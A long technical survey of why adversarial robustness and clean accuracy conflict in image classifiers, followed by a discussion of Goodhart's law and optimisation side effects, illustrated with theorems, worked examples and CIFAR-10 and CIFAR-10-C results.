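The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 images, which were either very noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet also had a few such images. In every dataset, the smallest distance was more than twice the budget, and test images were just as far from training images of other classes.

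Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes allow a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy. This classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible image of each class and chooses the closest class. Suppose all CIFAR-10 classes really are at least 0.212 apart. A perturbation of 0.031 leaves an image at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other, so the prediction can't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is not inherent in image classification.

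The proof is sound, but it requires knowing every possible image in each class, and a real classifier has only a sample. A new photograph of a cat may lie closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat, although all of these images are far apart. Two unrelated photographs almost always differ by more than 0.2 in at least one of their 3,072 values, whether or not they have the same label.

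The measurement also can't rule out the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from their task, with the numbers used above, the closest two with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over 30 times the required gap of 0.12. Yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on that task, because an attacked input only has to land where inputs with the other label are likely to occur, even if no input in the sample is nearby.

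Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this task are not truly separated, because normal distributions have no limits and therefore overlap. This is correct for the whole distribution, but measuring distances within a sample would not reveal the overlap. They acknowledge that their own measurements don't imply perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution, but argue that close pairs of images from different classes must at least be rare.

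Human vision is already an accurate and robust classifier, since people label slightly altered images as they label the originals. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks also use fragile features. Human performance therefore shows that robustness is compatible with human-level accuracy, but not necessarily with a network's higher score. The argument is weaker still on CIFAR-10, where Bartoldson and colleagues found perturbations within the usual budget that change what people see.

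### Too few images

Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, the training images may not be enough to find it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, a network adversarially trained with PGD was both accurate and robust on training images, but much less so on test images. Clean accuracy fell from 99.8% on training images to 83.5% on test images, and accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 93.5% to 43.5%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work on new images, and stresses the amount of training data.

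*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how robust training can also reduce clean accuracy when data is limited. The explanation doesn't require wrong labels, noise or an overly simple classifier. It uses linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding the results.

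Suppose the true rule is to add the first and third of three input values, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 1). The training set has one example, the input (0, 0, 1) with target 1. Many weights fit it, and the method picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Adding a second example, the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct target of 1, changes the smallest weights that fit the data to (0.5, 0.5, 1).

The first weight has improved, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. How much this matters depends on which values vary most in ordinary inputs. Suppose the three values are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the mean square is 1 for the first and 10 for the second.

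- With one example, the average squared error is 1² × 1 = 1.
- With both, it is 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.75.

Adding a correct example has made the predictions worse. Adding perturbed images can do the same, because they constrain the classifier's behaviour only near the training images. The problem disappears when there are enough examples to determine every weight. It also disappears when the inputs vary equally in all directions, because choosing the smallest weights then favours the right solutions.

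The remedy is robust self-training, which several groups had proposed in 2019 to improve robustness:

1. Train a standard classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new classifier on both sets, with a loss on the clean images and a loss on perturbed versions of them.

The standard classifier's labels keep the new classifier accurate on typical images, and the perturbed images make it robust. The corresponding rule in the regression example is to find the weights that fit both data points while keeping predictions on ordinary inputs as close as possible to the standard solution's. These weights are about (0.91, 0.09, 1), and their average squared error is only 0.09.

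Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with no noise and unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the standard solution, and its robust error equals its clean error. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), found that self-training removed most of the conflict in a curve-fitting problem.

The experiments on CIFAR-10 used 500,000 unlabelled images and measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

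| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Min-max | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Min-max | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

In a like-for-like comparison, the unlabelled images reduced the clean-accuracy gap from 7.9 to 4.6 points for min-max training and from 11.2 to 6.7 points for TRADES. A shortage of data therefore explains a substantial part of the original gap. The theorem's prediction of no loss in clean accuracy did not hold at this budget, although at small budgets self-training had a lower clean error than standard training without unlabelled images.

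The loss on the standard classifier's labels seems to be essential to the gain in clean accuracy. A method that used the same unlabelled images only to make predictions consistent under perturbation had 83.2% clean accuracy, so the images alone do not explain the gain.

Earlier experiments seem to contradict this explanation. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, particularly on MNIST, and reduced it as the number grew. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank with more labelled images. Both findings can be true for different amounts of training data. Min and colleagues proved for a simple model that, when perturbations are small, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. When perturbations are large enough to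 change the true label, a gap remains even with unlimited data.

### Classifiers that are too simple

Training can also only find classifiers that the network can represent. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructs tasks where every simple classifier is fragile but a more complex one is both accurate and robust.

In the first task, every input value is either +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 51%. A linear classifier that adds up the values and takes the sign of the sum is almost always right if there are enough values. With 40,000 values and label +1, the sum averages 800 with a standard deviation of about 200. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can move the sum by 20,000, far more than enough to reverse its sign.

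Rounding each value to the nearest of +1 and −1 before adding removes the perturbation, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. But rounding is nonlinear, so no linear classifier can do it. Nakkiran proves that for linear classifiers that only add up some of the values, the robust error must approach 100% as the clean error approaches zero. Someone who tested only these classifiers could wrongly conclude that the conflict comes from the task rather than from the classifiers. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the weak features vary continuously, so rounding can't recover their original values.

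In a second task, a robust classifier must do far more than round. Most of the input is a string of n zeros and ones, and the label is a function of that string so irregular that no fast program predicts it better than guessing. One additional value reveals the label, but only through a difference of size ε. A standard classifier can read this value and make no errors. The attacker can erase the difference, so a robust classifier must compute the function from the string, which takes time exponential in n.

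Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to appear in nature, but suggests that a similar conflict could arise if the function were merely too hard for networks of the size people use. Mądry and colleagues' finding that small networks can fail under adversarial training fits this explanation. Kim and Wang also consider limited capacity a cause of the gap on CIFAR-10, because perturbations within the usual budget rarely change an image's class noticeably.

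Fitting a finite set of images doesn't require the same capacity as correctly classifying every possible image and all inputs near it. This weakens Raghunathan and colleagues' objection that networks are flexible enough because they can fit even random labels.

A theorem from March 2026 gives an estimate of the capacity required. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, define a classifier's stability as the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest input with a different prediction. Consider a network with P parameters that fits n training examples with d values each. If it fits them better than any classifier of its kind could fit the whole distribution, its stability is at most about

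√(P/(n·d)),

multiplied by a constant. (When P is not much larger than n, a second limit that does not depend on P can be the larger of the two, and it then applies instead. It also shrinks as d grows.) With about as many parameters as training examples, stability must therefore shrink as the number of input values grows. To prevent this, the network needs about n·d parameters. For CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million.

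This number can't be used as a threshold because the constant is unknown and, if images occupy a lower-dimensional part of pixel space, their effective dimension replaces 3,072. The theorem also assumes isoperimetry, meaning that any gradually changing function has nearly the same value for almost all inputs. Normal distributions have this property, but von Berg and colleagues leave open whether real images do. Finally, the theorem assumes that no classifier of the chosen kind is perfect on the whole distribution, either because some labels are noisy or because the networks are too limited.

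More parameters are necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since a large network trained without a sensitivity term can still have almost no robust accuracy. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, stability generally rose with network width, which agrees with the theory. But the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks had only about 50% test accuracy, so their results are weak evidence about classifiers near the current limits of accuracy. Stability is also an average, so it can be high even when many images are close to the decision boundary.

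### How far the robust boundary moves

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) studies two-label classifiers that can have any shape, so simplicity no longer limits them. Its theorem compares the most robust classifier for a budget ε with the best clean classifier, which picks the more probable label for every input.

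Each classifier divides the space of inputs into two regions. The theorem limits the Hausdorff distance between the regions with the same label, which is the furthest that any point of one lies from the other. Within any bounded part of the space, this distance is at most

- C₀√ε if the best clean boundary may have corners;
- C₁ε if it is smooth.

The constants do not depend on ε, so reducing the budget to a quarter halves the first limit and quarters the second.

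A simplified version of the proof explains the difference. Suppose the robust classifier's positive region extends a distance D beyond the best clean region, to where negative inputs are more common. Relabelling a ball there as negative would correct more errors than it causes, and this benefit grows in proportion to D because the theorem assumes that negative inputs become steadily more common further from the boundary. But the ball also creates new boundary, which makes nearby inputs vulnerable to attack. If the ball's radius is proportional to D, this harm is proportional to ε/D. Once D is much larger than √ε, the benefit exceeds the harm, so the original classifier can't have been the most robust. A ball of fixed size fits beside a smooth boundary, which makes both the harm and the largest possible D proportional to ε.

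The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as one about linear classifiers and contrast their own result with earlier work on simple classifiers. The two results are compatible because they concern different budgets. Tsipras and colleagues fix the distribution and assume a budget of at least 2η, so their theorem does not apply to smaller budgets. Morris and colleagues describe what happens as the budget shrinks. Their theorem also requires continuous distributions, whereas the task used by Tsipras and colleagues has a strong feature with only two possible values.

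The theorem limits the distance between the boundaries, but this doesn't translate directly into a limit on the accuracy lost, because many inputs can lie between two boundaries that are close together. For example, moving the threshold of the classifier that averages 10,000 weak features from 0 to 0.06 moves its boundary by only 0.06 in the ℓ∞ norm. Clean accuracy still falls from 99.9% to about 50%, because the classifier now labels nearly every input as negative.

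Its constants are also too large or too uncertain to apply to images. In the smooth case, C₁ is proportional to the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these, so at 8/255 the limit is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, times an unknown constant. No two images are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so the limit is meaningful only if that constant is very small.

A second theorem covers classifiers trained on a finite sample. With high probability, the same limits hold if the sample size is at least about

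(1/ε)^(C·d),

where C lies between 3/2 and 3. Even with C = 3/2, a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255 give a number with more than 6,900 digits. The requirement is so large because the proof needs samples close to every point in the space. Networks succeed with far fewer images because photographs have structure that the theorem doesn't use.

Morris and colleagues assume that inputs occur everywhere and that both labels are possible near the boundary, so even the best clean classifier makes errors. Yang and colleagues instead assume empty space between the classes. Photographs may not fit either set of assumptions.

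### Judging a measured gap

Whether a classifier can be both robust and accurate depends only on the images, their labels and the perturbation budget. If perturbations within the budget can change what an image shows, or can disrupt all of the most accurate features, more data or computation cannot remove the conflict. The proofs use artificial distributions, and nobody has derived from them a minimum loss of accuracy for photographs.

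A robust classifier can exist but be hard to learn. Nakkiran describes two examples. In one, by Schmidt and colleagues, learning a robust classifier takes many more samples than learning an accurate one. In the other, by Bubeck and colleagues, it takes an impractical amount of computation, under standard cryptographic assumptions. A developer can test for a shortage of data by training standard and robust networks on increasingly large datasets and comparing their clean accuracies. If the gap keeps shrinking, at least part of it comes from having too little data. If it grows, the cause is less certain, because the gap can grow before it shrinks.

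Training may also miss a better classifier that the same network could learn from the same images. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, with TRADES at β = 3, this raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy against ten-step PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. The data, budget and main loss were unchanged, so the lower clean accuracy without dropout was avoidable. However, with min-max training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

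The measured gap in accuracy between a standard network and a robust one is an upper estimate of the unavoidable loss of accuracy at that level of robustness, provided that the standard network is as accurate as possible. Any network that is equally robust and more accurate lowers the estimate. The large gaps of 2019 were mostly avoidable, since later networks became both more accurate and more robust. Neither the theorems nor the experiments show whether any classifier could recover the last two or three percentage points on CIFAR-10.

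## When optimising one objective worsens properties left out

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy each have a term in the training loss, so a developer can trade one for the other by changing β. People also want things from a classifier that neither term measures, such as probabilities that match its actual error rate. Optimising an objective damages the properties it leaves out only under some conditions, which depend mainly on how good the omitted property was to begin with and whether it competes with the objective for a limited resource.

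### Goodhart's law and the claim to test

This argument is often called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control (recounted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

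People use the name for several different claims. Suppose training optimises a measure X, and people also care about a property Y. The claim can be that:

- X stops being informative about Y;
- Y ends up lower than it could have been;
- Y ends up lower than it was at the start.

Training for one objective rarely finds the best possible value of another, so a property left out of training will usually end up lower than it could have been. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, therefore separates two kinds of loss in such a property. The ideal loss is its best achievable value minus its value after optimisation. The actual loss is its starting value minus its value after optimisation, and is negative if optimisation helped. Only a positive actual loss means that optimising the measure made the property worse.

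### A model with a shared budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a world by a list of numbers called attributes. People value all of them, so the total value U rises whenever any attribute rises. Only combinations that satisfy a constraint C ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any of them uses up some of a common resource. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. An optimiser maximises an objective subject to this constraint, but the objective depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

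By their Theorem 1, if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute has its lowest possible value there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the process has settled while one omitted attribute is still above its minimum.
2. Lower that attribute slightly. The objective doesn't change, because it doesn't refer to the attribute, but C falls and some resource becomes free.
3. Spend the freed resource on a named attribute. The new state is possible and the objective is higher.
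4. The objective was therefore not at its maximum, so the process can't have settled.

The final state may still be better than the starting one, because the named attributes have risen. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes the total value below any level u that one cares to name:

- For every u, the states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Moving far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.
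- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The table below is an illustration calculated from this constraint, with an invented starting point and no attribute below 0. The objective includes only advertising revenue and quality of engagement, added together.

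| Stage | Attributes | Objective | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Slack used up | 3.7, 3.7, 6, 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Equal split | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Value back at its starting level | 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| End | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The squares add up to 80 at the start, so the first two attributes can grow for a while without reducing the others. After that, every gain takes resource from the last two. The value still rises at first, because a unit of resource increases a small attribute more than a large one. It peaks at 20, when the split is equal, and then falls. The ideal loss is 5.9 and the actual loss is 1.9.

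Nearly all of the actual loss in value comes at the end. The value is still 16 when the objective has reached 14.0, then falls by 1.86 over the last 0.14 of the objective. An optimiser that stopped earlier would have done some good. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result for AI agents, showing that a suitable but imperfect objective can lead to better results than the present ones if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

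The change in value depends just as much on the starting point. Optimising the same objective from (2, 2, 2, 2), which has a value of 8, leads to the same final state and raises the value by 6.1. If optimisation starts at (5, 5, 5, 5), the value falls from the first step.

### Neth's criticism of the model

Neth argues that the first condition of Theorem 2 is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm by itself. In Neth's example, the value is the sum of two attributes, x and y, which can't be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. An optimiser that starts at (2, 2) and maximises only x ends near (4.25, 0). The value rises from 4 to 4.25, although 6.64 was possible. The condition holds, but y can't fall far enough to outweigh the gain in x.

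The recommendation example has a similar safeguard. Lowering an attribute below 0 would raise its square, which would use up resource instead of freeing it. The model therefore fits this constraint only when attributes are at least 0, and the loss of value stops at 1.9.

The condition is too strong because it excludes any value function with a lower bound, yet optimisation can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. A classifier's accuracy can't fall below 0%, and many other scores have similar limits, so a guarantee of unlimited harm is of little use for classifiers.

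Neth proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, every best possible state has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum, so optimising the measure can't reach a best state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the starting state, so optimisation must make the state worse.

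Actual Balance guarantees harm, but it is a stronger condition than necessary. In the four-attribute example, setting one omitted attribute to 0 still allows a value of 17.3, with the other three at about 5.8. This is higher than the starting value of 16, so Actual Balance fails, but optimisation still lowers the value to 14.1. By Theorem 1, optimisation drives all the omitted attributes to their minimum, so harm is certain whenever the starting value is higher than the best value possible with all of them at their minimum, which is 14.1 in the example.

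Neth's criticism makes the quality of the starting point the main issue, but it doesn't refute Theorem 1. Neth also acknowledges that the results concern the long run. They don't predict how soon the harm begins, or whether training will continue long enough to reach it.

### Why an arbitrary property is as likely to rise as to fall

The general argument depends on the model's assumptions that people value every attribute and that every attribute uses up resources. Without them, optimisation can't be expected to lower every property left out of the loss. For example, the share of test images that a classifier labels "frog" and the share it gives any other label always add up to 100%, so reducing label error can't lower both. Every property has an opposite in this way, so optimisation should raise a property chosen without regard to what anyone wants as often as it lowers it.

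People have often worked to keep the properties they care about high, so a change made for some other reason is more likely to lower them than to raise them further. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives this as a reason to expect the side effects of an AI system's actions to be negative on average.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned the same idea into a method for simulated robots. The robot infers people's preferences from the state of their surroundings when it arrives. In one test, a person had walked through a room without breaking a vase. The robot inferred that broken vases were bad and went around the vase, although it had been told only to reach the door.

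In another of their tests, the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. The fact that it was intact was therefore no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot broke it. This shows a limit of the reply, because a valued property is likely to be high only if someone's choices have affected it.

Whether optimising one objective should be expected to worsen a classifier's other properties therefore depends on the baseline. A network with random parameters is no more accurate than guessing, so training can improve many valued properties at once with little risk of worsening any. Researchers have spent years choosing the architectures and training settings of standard models for high clean accuracy, so adding a sensitivity term leaves that accuracy more room to fall than to rise. The same reasoning gives no grounds to expect harm to a property that nobody has selected for, directly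 or indirectly.

### What one training step does to an omitted property

A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there, makes both the objection and the reply exact. Let P be the objective, written so that higher is better, and let Q be an omitted property. Both depend on the network's parameters. A gradient step of size η moves the parameters by η∇P, and so

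change in Q ≈ η (∇Q · ∇P) + ½η² (∇Pᵀ H ∇P),

where H holds the second derivatives of Q with respect to the parameters.

The first part contains the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Improving P also improves Q if the inner product is positive, and worsens Q if it is negative. Replacing Q with its opposite reverses the sign, so optimisation in general favours neither direction.

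If Q is already at its maximum, however, its gradient is zero, so the first part is zero whatever P is. Q curves downwards or not at all in every direction from a maximum, so the second part is negative or zero. The property can therefore only fall or stay the same.

The fall is small if the step is small. For a step of length 0.1, a property with a slope of 1 along the step changes by 0.1, while a property at its peak with a curvature of −2 falls by 0.01. Halving the step halves the first change but quarters the second.

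Most changes to a network can lower a property even when that property is not exactly at its peak. Suppose a network has 10,000 parameters, and a property Q falls away from its peak equally fast in all directions, in proportion to the squared distance. If the network takes a random step a tenth as long as its distance from the peak, Q rises only if the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of the peak is above 0.05. For random directions, this cosine has a standard deviation of 0.01, so fewer than one step in a million raises Q. However, a typical step increases Q's shortfall from its peak by only about 1%.

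Real networks are much flatter in some directions than in others. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used the same expansion to study forgetting, in which a network trained on one task gets worse at it while learning another. At the end of the first task, the slope of its loss is close to zero. If learning the second task then changes the parameters by Δw, the first task's loss rises by about

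½ Δwᵀ H Δw ≤ ½ λ ‖Δw‖²,

where H now holds the second derivatives of that loss and λ is its largest curvature. The rise reaches this limit only if Δw points in the steepest direction. With many parameters, a change made for an unrelated reason is likely to be almost perpendicular to any one direction, so the damage can be far below the limit.

They tested the idea on two tasks made by rearranging the pixels of MNIST digits. Forgetting was 1.6 when they used settings that favour flat minima for both tasks, 4.8 when they used them only for the first, 12.5 when they used them only for the second, and 19.4 when they used them for neither. The flatness of the first task's loss therefore mattered more than the second's. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) uses the same approximation to compare training that uses gradients with training that uses only loss values.

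The expansion also helps explain what happens as β grows. A standard model is near a minimum of its label error on the training images. Adding a sensitivity term with a small weight β moves the minimum of the total loss by a distance proportional to β. The sensitivity term falls in proportion to β, but the label error rises only in proportion to β². The first gains in robustness should therefore increase label error less than later gains of the same size.

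The CIFAR-10 sweep with TRADES shows this pattern only qualitatively, because it measured accuracy on test images and the networks' weights had moved much further than a small step.

Test accuracy can also rise. The parameters that maximise it usually differ from those that minimise the training loss, so a standard model can still improve on new images. This would explain why the MNIST networks made fewer errors on clean digits after training with FGSM.

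### What the properties of a classifier compete for

Applying the shared-budget model to a classifier requires specifying the scarce resource. It could be features, as in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, where clean accuracy depends on weak features that a robust classifier must ignore. It could also be capacity, since small networks can fail under adversarial training. Data can also be scarce, because a limited set of images leaves much of the classifier's behaviour undetermined.

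Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, divide the error of any trained model into parts due to limited capacity, limited data and incomplete optimisation, and describe how training can favour shortcuts. For example, a network that learns to recognise insects in natural photographs may rely on the leaves behind them and fail when an insect appears on another background. If leaves predict the label in the training images, the network can reduce the label error without keeping separate features for the insect itself. Training then favours the more convenient feature over the ability to recognise insects on other backgrounds, which the loss leaves out.

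This is a plausible case of competition, but it doesn't supply the constraint function C that Theorem 1 requires. The proof also requires that lowering any omitted attribute frees something that a named attribute can use. This may not hold in a network, where all the properties depend on the same parameters. For example, a filter that responds to an animal's outline may help with clean, perturbed and rotated images. Properties that share such a feature can rise and fall together, and weakening the filter would free nothing useful.

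The fixed budget is a poor fit too. A commenter on the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that the model rules out efficiency gains by assumption, giving the example of a person who sleeps on the floor for no reason and would be better off in the bed in every respect. The objection goes slightly too far, since the first stage of the four-attribute example raises two attributes without lowering any. But once the slack is gone, no attribute can rise unless another falls, and nothing in the model can enlarge the budget.

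Much of the progress in robust training has come from raising clean and robust accuracy together. Synthetic images and larger networks did this, and on SVHN dropout did it without any new images. The networks were evidently not making full use of their data and capacity, so we can't assume that a trade-off measured at one time is fixed.

Finally, the theorem describes a fully maximised objective, but developers stop training long before that point. In the four-attribute example, the value falls below its starting level only in the last 1% of the objective's range, so a classifier might never reach the corresponding stage.

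### When the measure itself goes wrong

A loss can also fail by measuring a property badly, which is a different problem from leaving it out. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising an imperfect measure can break its link with the goal. Each has a counterpart in robust training:

- In the regressional type, selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score. The network with the best validation result is probably partly lucky.
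- In the extremal type, optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Accuracy against FGSM is a fair guide to robustness until training bends the loss and masks the gradients.
- In the causal type, an intervention changes the measure without changing the goal. Doubling a linear classifier's weights can shrink the gradient penalty, although an attacker needs no larger perturbation than before.
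- In the adversarial type, someone with other aims exploits the measure. An attacker who knows that a classifier resists small ℓ∞ perturbations can rotate the image instead.

A better attack or penalty can fix many of these failures, but it can't protect properties that the measure was not designed to cover.

The statistics of imperfect measures help explain when optimisation harms omitted properties. Suppose a score is the sum of the true goal and an error, and optimisation keeps only the candidates with the highest scores. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that if the error is independent of the goal, the selected candidates are on average no worse than random ones, so harm requires the error to depend on the goal. Even with an independent error, the selected candidates' advantage over random ones can disappear if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are relatively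 common, because the highest scores may then come almost entirely from errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. They estimate that when errors follow a power law and the correlation between score and goal is 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% of candidates can become counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. When errors are normally distributed, the correlation among the top candidates fades very slowly as selection gets stricter.

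For the average to fall below that of random candidates, the goal and the error have to be related. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case where large errors tend to occur when the goal is low. In one version, doubling an already high cut-off score reduces the expected goal to about a quarter. They also study goals and errors that are jointly normal. There, the expected goal among the selected candidates is roughly the cut-off score multiplied by

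(covariance of goal and score) / (variance of score).

The covariance plays the same role as the inner product of gradients. If the goal varies more than the error, as they assume, the covariance is always positive and selection keeps helping. For an omitted property, the covariance need not be positive.

Accuracy scores lie between 0% and 100%, so results about unlimited extremes hardly apply to them. For a classifier, it matters more whether the omitted property depends on something the objective changes.

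### Harm, no change or benefit

Optimising one objective is likely to harm another property when that property is already near its best value and depends on features or capacity that could serve the objective instead. The risk grows as training continues past the point where both can improve. The clearest example is the drop in clean accuracy at large β, although clean accuracy has its own term in the loss.

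If a property left out of the loss hardly changes along the direction in which training moves the parameters, we have no reason to expect training to affect it much. Unrelated quantities in large networks commonly behave this way. In a network with ten million parameters, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.0003. The gradients of real properties aren't random, so a developer can't assume that two properties are unrelated just because the network is large.

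A property left out of the loss tends to improve when it starts low and depends on the same features as the objective. It can also improve when the added term supplies information that the training images lack. Both are more likely early in training, or when the developer has more data or a larger network.

Adding a term for an omitted property changes which properties are at risk. In the four-attribute example, an objective that weights all its named attributes equally leads to these final states:

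| Attributes named | Final state | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10.0 |
| First two | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| First three | 5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0 | 17.3 |
| All four | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.0 |

Each term added to the objective raises the final value and keeps the attribute it covers from being driven down. But the fourth attribute, which starts at 6, ends at 0 unless the objective includes it.

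Label error has the same limitation for a classifier, since it leaves out adversarial sensitivity. Adding a sensitivity term corrects this for one norm and one perturbation budget, but leaves rotations, other norms and the accuracy of the stated probabilities as unprotected as sensitivity was before. Training can still improve or worsen these properties, depending on the combined gradient of the two terms.

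Even an objective that includes every attribute can lower the overall value if its weights are wrong. With weights of 10, 10, 1 and 1 on the four attributes, optimisation ends near (7.0, 7.0, 0.7, 0.7), where the value is 15.5, lower than at the start. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove that, when the set of possible states is bounded, for any point on the Pareto front, however little people value it, some objective that rises with every attribute leads there. In the example, the least valuable such point has a value of 10. The theorem does not show that a developer is likely to choose such an objective, but it is a reason to treat the choice of β as part of specifying the objective.

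Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. If the optimiser has to keep the omitted attributes constant, the total value in the example stops at 19.5. If people also keep changing which attributes the objective names, always choosing those where extra resource adds the most and the least value, the total reaches 20. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute, and people often use a simplified objective because attributes are hard to measure. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when things start getting worse, though this also requires someone to notice the decline.

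Developers of classifiers can measure many properties that they leave out of the loss. They can check these properties on validation images and lower β or stop training when one of them declines. But once a developer uses such a measurement to choose between networks, it also becomes a target, so the final measurement needs separate test images, just as it does for accuracy.

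## Testing the properties the loss does not mention

Robust training has made some properties that the loss leaves out worse and others better. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2022, and their robust CIFAR-10 networks had clean accuracies of about 84 to 88%. Current robust networks reach 94 or 95%, so the old experiments are a better guide to which properties change than to how much.

Lower clean accuracy complicates every comparison. A robust network that mislabels more ordinary images will usually mislabel more foggy ones too, even if the sensitivity term has no particular effect on how it handles fog.

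### Fog, contrast and noise

CIFAR-10-C is a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of damage, called corruptions, at five levels of severity. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used it to compare a standard network with an adversarially trained one. These are some of their results, averaged over the five levels:

| Images | Standard | Adversarially trained | Change in points |
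|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | −9.0 |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | −7.9 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | −17.3 |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | −5.3 |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | +12.1 |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | +15.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | +23.4 |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | +3.7 |

Accuracy fell on the seven corruptions where the standard network scored above 80.7% and rose on the eight where it scored below 80.5%. This fits the expectation that a change made for another reason lowers high values and raises low ones. Part of the pattern was nearly unavoidable, though, because a network with 87.3% clean accuracy could hardly match the standard network's 94.9% on brightened images.

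Dividing each accuracy by the same network's clean accuracy removes most of that effect. On brightened images, the adversarially trained network keeps 99.8% of its clean accuracy and the standard one 98.6%. Fog is the only corruption on which the adversarially trained network keeps a smaller share, 83% compared with the standard network's 93%. By this measure, lower clean accuracy accounts for the other six declines.

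The averages hide large losses on some corruptions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) had already reported such losses on severe fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues quote a drop in accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% at the most severe contrast level, far more than clean accuracy usually falls. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that adversarial training, unlike the other methods it tested, improved accuracy on every broad type of corruption, but that all the methods reduced accuracy on fog and contrast.

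Summarizing the results differently can reverse the conclusion. Average accuracy rose by 3.7 points, but the benchmark's usual score, mean corruption error, worsened from 100 to 108. This score divides the error on each corruption by the standard network's error before averaging, so an increase from 5.1% to 13.0% on brightened images counts as more than a doubling.

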